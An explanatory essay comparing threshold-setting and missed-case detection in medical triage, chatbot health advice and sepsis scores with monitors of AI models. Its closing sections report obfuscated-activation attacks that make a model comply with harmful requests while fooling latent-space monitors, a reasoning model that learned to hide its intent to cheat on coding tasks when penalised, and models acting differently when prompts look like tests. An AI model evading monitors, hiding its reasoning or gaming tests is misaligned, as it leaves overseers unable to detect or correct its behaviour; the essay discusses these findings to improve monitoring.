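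More realistic tests can also make chatbots look worse. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a British trial with 1,298 adults. Chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenarios, but 34% when participants described them in their own words. Participants often left out details that the diagnosis depended on, and they did no better than people who used a search engine. The trial gives little reason to assume real conversations are safer than single prompts, though OpenAI is right that the two differ.

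Newer models still miss emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of the 50 emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. Because there were only 50 emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5's true undertriage rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

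### Similar rankings, different thresholds

A chatbot that chooses among levels of urgency has thresholds, even though nobody wrote them down. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) worked out how these thresholds differ between chatbots. With a language model's help, they wrote 112 psychiatric cases, a quarter of them emergencies, and asked each chatbot to assign each case one of four urgency levels.

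The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergency answers (5.5%). They mostly erred on the side of caution, as 763 of their 786 wrong answers were too urgent. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, classifying only 20% correctly. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite pattern and did best on the middle levels, so a lack of extreme cases in the training data cannot fully explain both results.

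All 15 chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency but set the thresholds between levels in different places. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more, as one would expect when a threshold is lowered. Weilnhammer and colleagues then fitted a rule for each chatbot that converted its answers to different levels. The rules improved accuracy on reworded messages about the same cases without reducing sensitivity to emergencies. This suggests a developer can correct some errors without retraining the model, although nobody yet knows whether the rules work on new cases.

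Moving a threshold would not fix every miss. In many of the 23 misses, the chatbot's explanation included the fact that the person was getting much worse, but also that there was no suicidal intent, violence or other standard sign of an emergency. These cases resemble heart attacks without chest pain. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a clinician would have caught none of them.

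Studies of AI triage often report only how well a model ranks patients. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They could pool four studies of adults in emergency departments, in which AI models ranked a patient who became critically ill above one who did not about 87% of the time. In four studies that compared AI directly with conventional triage, AI did better by 6.5 to 12 percentage points.

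These are good results, but Ashour and colleagues stress that better ranking does not prove that a system misses fewer cases at the threshold a hospital uses. Few of the studies reported enough to check this. The review's estimate of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms, comes from a model with assumed thresholds and base rates, and nobody has observed these changes in a hospital.

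### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

Sepsis models have a longer record in real hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of those cases. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have given doctors new information in about 7% of sepsis cases.

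When Epic revised the model in 2022, it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the score depend less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. The figures from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how well the current version performs.

The change to antibiotic orders matters because an order is evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection. A model that uses it can score well by repeating the doctor's judgement. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured this effect with records from Michigan, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated how often Epic's model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without, using predictions from different parts of the stay:

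| Predictions counted | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| The whole stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before doctors ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. Before they ordered one, the model did barely better than chance. Doctors are slowest to suspect sepsis in atypical patients, so a score that depends on doctors' suspicion will probably help those patients least. A hospital that uses the revised model should repeat this comparison on its own records, separately for each group.

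### Detecting a failure and warning of one

Monitors of AI models have the same problem with timing. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a simple failure in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. They call the first repeated token (a fragment of text) the onset. An alarm after the onset detects the failure, while an alarm before it leaves time to stop or redirect the model.

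They generated ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts with each of three small open models. Most of their monitors were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token. Their evaluation has three steps:

1. On one set of answers, find the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the healthy answers set off an alarm.
2. Keep that threshold fixed and run the monitor on new answers.
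3. Record whether each first alarm comes before or after the onset.

The usual measure, how well a monitor ranks failed answers above healthy ones, proved almost useless for judging warnings. A rule that flags any answer at the length limit scored nearly perfectly, although it can never give a warning. For one model, Apertus, ranking the probes by this measure agreed only weakly with ranking them by how much they flagged of the stretch just before the failure began.

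Some probes gave real warnings. On Apertus and Llama, more than half of the first alarms came before the onset, typically by 137 to 232 tokens. On Mistral, most came after it. If 30 of 1,000 answers fail, a probe flags all 30, and 60% of its first alarms are early, the developer could stop 18 failures in time but would also get up to about 49 false alarms among the 970 healthy answers. A report that gave only the 100% detection rate would omit the fact that 12 of the warnings came too late.

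A hospital can evaluate a sepsis score in the same way, counting an alert as a warning only if it comes before the first blood culture. But doctors order the culture when they suspect sepsis, which may be late in the disease for atypical patients. For these patients, it would be better to measure the alert's timing from the first signs of illness, as dated by a chart review.

### Five conditions for using medicine's methods elsewhere

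The methods that hospitals use to find and correct missed cases depend on five conditions. They hold to different degrees in the three settings:

| Condition | Hospital scores | Learned triage | Monitors of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal rises with severity | Usually, but less in atypical groups | Usually, with some odd exceptions | For some failures, and sometimes only once they have begun |
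| Group membership is known | Often, from records | Only if the user mentions it | For known kinds of input or failure |
| Outcomes are eventually confirmed | Deaths and admissions, mostly | Seldom | For visible failures, but not hidden ones |
| The score keeps its meaning across versions | Mostly | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| The monitored party does not adapt | Mostly | Partly | No |

### A signal that rises with severity

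Lowering a threshold catches more of the severe cases without too many false alarms only if severe cases tend to score higher than other cases. In hospitals they usually do, and the exceptions have familiar causes, such as a drug that keeps the pulse slow. Learned systems can have stranger exceptions because nobody chose the signals they respond to. For example, a learned system might miss a suicidal patient because normal blood results lowered the patient's score.

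When severe cases tend to score lower than non-severe ones, lowering the threshold is a worse way to catch them than flagging people at random. Suppose non-severe cases have an average score of 0 and severe ones −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 flags 16% of the non-severe cases and 7% of the severe ones. To catch 84% of the severe cases, the threshold has to fall to −1.5, where it also flags 93% of the others. Random flagging that caught the same share of severe cases would flag about 84% of the others. The developer has to find the misleading input and remove it, or add another signal.

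What carries over to monitors of AI models depends on the failure and the model. De Negri and colleagues used probes and found a usable early signal in two of the three models they studied. In Karne's less encouraging test of safety monitors, WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful requests that a chatbot had complied with. A monitor may have learned to respond to how obviously harmful a request looks, which is a poor stand-in for severity.

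### Known groups

A hospital usually has a patient's age, sex and medicines on record, so it can calculate a group's missed-case rate and set a separate threshold for that group. A chatbot has only what the user types or uploads. If an 80-year-old describes a mild fever without mentioning her age or the drug that suppresses her immune system, the chatbot can't tell which group's threshold to apply. A developer can reduce the problem by having the chatbot ask about age, medicines and long-term illnesses before it gives advice on urgency.

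Even tests that specify the patient's group seldom show whether that group fares worse. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports undertriage in 10% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of Doubao's, but does not compare these rates with those for younger people. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared groups and found undertriage in 17.0% of answers about Black patients and 14.3% of answers about White patients. Their data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients, so they do not establish equal treatment.

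For a monitor of AI models, the groups may be languages, kinds of task or kinds of failure. A developer can label the known groups and set thresholds for each group and each model, since a probe that warns of failures early in one model may only detect them once they occur in another. The dangerous group is a kind of failure that nobody has seen. There is no data for calibrating its threshold, so the developer has to rely on reviews of unfamiliar and randomly chosen cases.

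### Confirmed outcomes

To measure sensitivity, someone must eventually find out which cases were severe. Hospitals can look up deaths and later admissions, though these records have biases. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn what happens to the user after the conversation ends.

Even when researchers can follow patients, the result may be ambiguous. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53% of patients a tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. The tool was presumably wrong about some of them, but others may have ignored good advice or gone to a different hospital. The review also gives undertriage rates from 2% to 17%, but these are shares of all assessments, so the share of urgent cases missed was probably higher.

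Researchers who use written cases don't have to wait for outcomes, but they have to rely on a panel's opinion instead. The asthma case shows how much can depend on one disputed label. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Researchers should report results with and without the disputed cases, so that readers can see whether the conclusion holds either way.

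Repetition loops are unusually easy to confirm because anyone can read the text. In De Negri and colleagues' study, a language model first labelled the failures. Human reviewers agreed with 97% to 99% of its labels but kept its placement of the onset in only 74% to 92% of cases. It is much harder to confirm that a model deceived its user or deliberately did poor work. If reviewers cannot recognise such a failure, they count it as a non-severe case, and the monitor's measured sensitivity will be higher than its true sensitivity. Developers can plant known failures to test a monitor, but the result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones.

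### A score that keeps its meaning

A NEWS2 score of 5 means the same this year as last year, unless the hospital changes how staff take the readings. When laboratories replace a test, they can set a new threshold, as they did in the Scottish troponin trial. Users of a learned system, however, may not notice that it has changed. Xiao and colleagues could check only the model name on the screen, and a company can change the underlying version or its instructions without telling users.

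Products also change quickly. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026. By June, OpenAI said the free version of ChatGPT matched its most advanced models on the company's own health tests, according to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In July, OpenAI announced a new service called Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News describes in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). The January result cannot tell us how safe the new service is.

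A newer version of a chatbot is not always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots in four model families. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points in one family and 7 in another, but fell by 5 and 3 in the other two. Changes in sensitivity to emergencies ranged from −4 to +7 points. The study tested each chatbot on only 28 emergencies, so these changes in sensitivity amount to one or two cases and could be due to chance. To detect a real loss of sensitivity, a developer needs to test on many more emergencies, including atypical ones.

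The practical remedy is for developers to keep a private set of severe cases from each group and test every new version on it before release. If the scores have moved, the developers reset the threshold. A probe needs even more care because it reads the internal activity of one particular model. Retraining that model may make the old threshold meaningless, and developers may have to refit the probe.

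### A monitored party that does not adapt

Every method of setting thresholds from calibration data requires past cases to be a fair guide to future ones. In medical triage they are, because an infection does not change its course to keep a patient's NEWS2 score below 5, and most patients want the alarm to work. People do adapt a little, since a caller may learn which words get an ambulance sent.

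Someone trying to misuse an AI model wants the alarm to fail. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's internal activity. They searched for inputs that would make the model comply with harmful requests while its activity looked harmless. In some tests, the share of harmful cases that a monitor caught at the same threshold fell from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the attacks still made the model comply.

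A model can also change in response to a monitor if developers train it on the monitor's verdicts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the written reasoning of another, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out. The alarm rate fell but the model often continued to cheat, much as a beta-blocker lowers the pulse without curing the infection.

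Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Test scores would then be poor calibration data for ordinary use, even if nobody had trained the model to evade the monitor.

When a monitored system can adapt to its monitor, a threshold fitted to old failures is the most fragile of medicine's methods. Random review holds up better because a low score does not exempt a case from it, but it works only if the reviewer can recognise the failure. Developers can also keep one monitor out of training and compare its alarms with those of the monitor they train against. If only the training monitor's alarms fall, the model has probably learned to hide the behaviour. If both monitors' alarms fall, the behaviour may have stopped, or the model may have learned to evade both, so developers still need people to examine unflagged cases.
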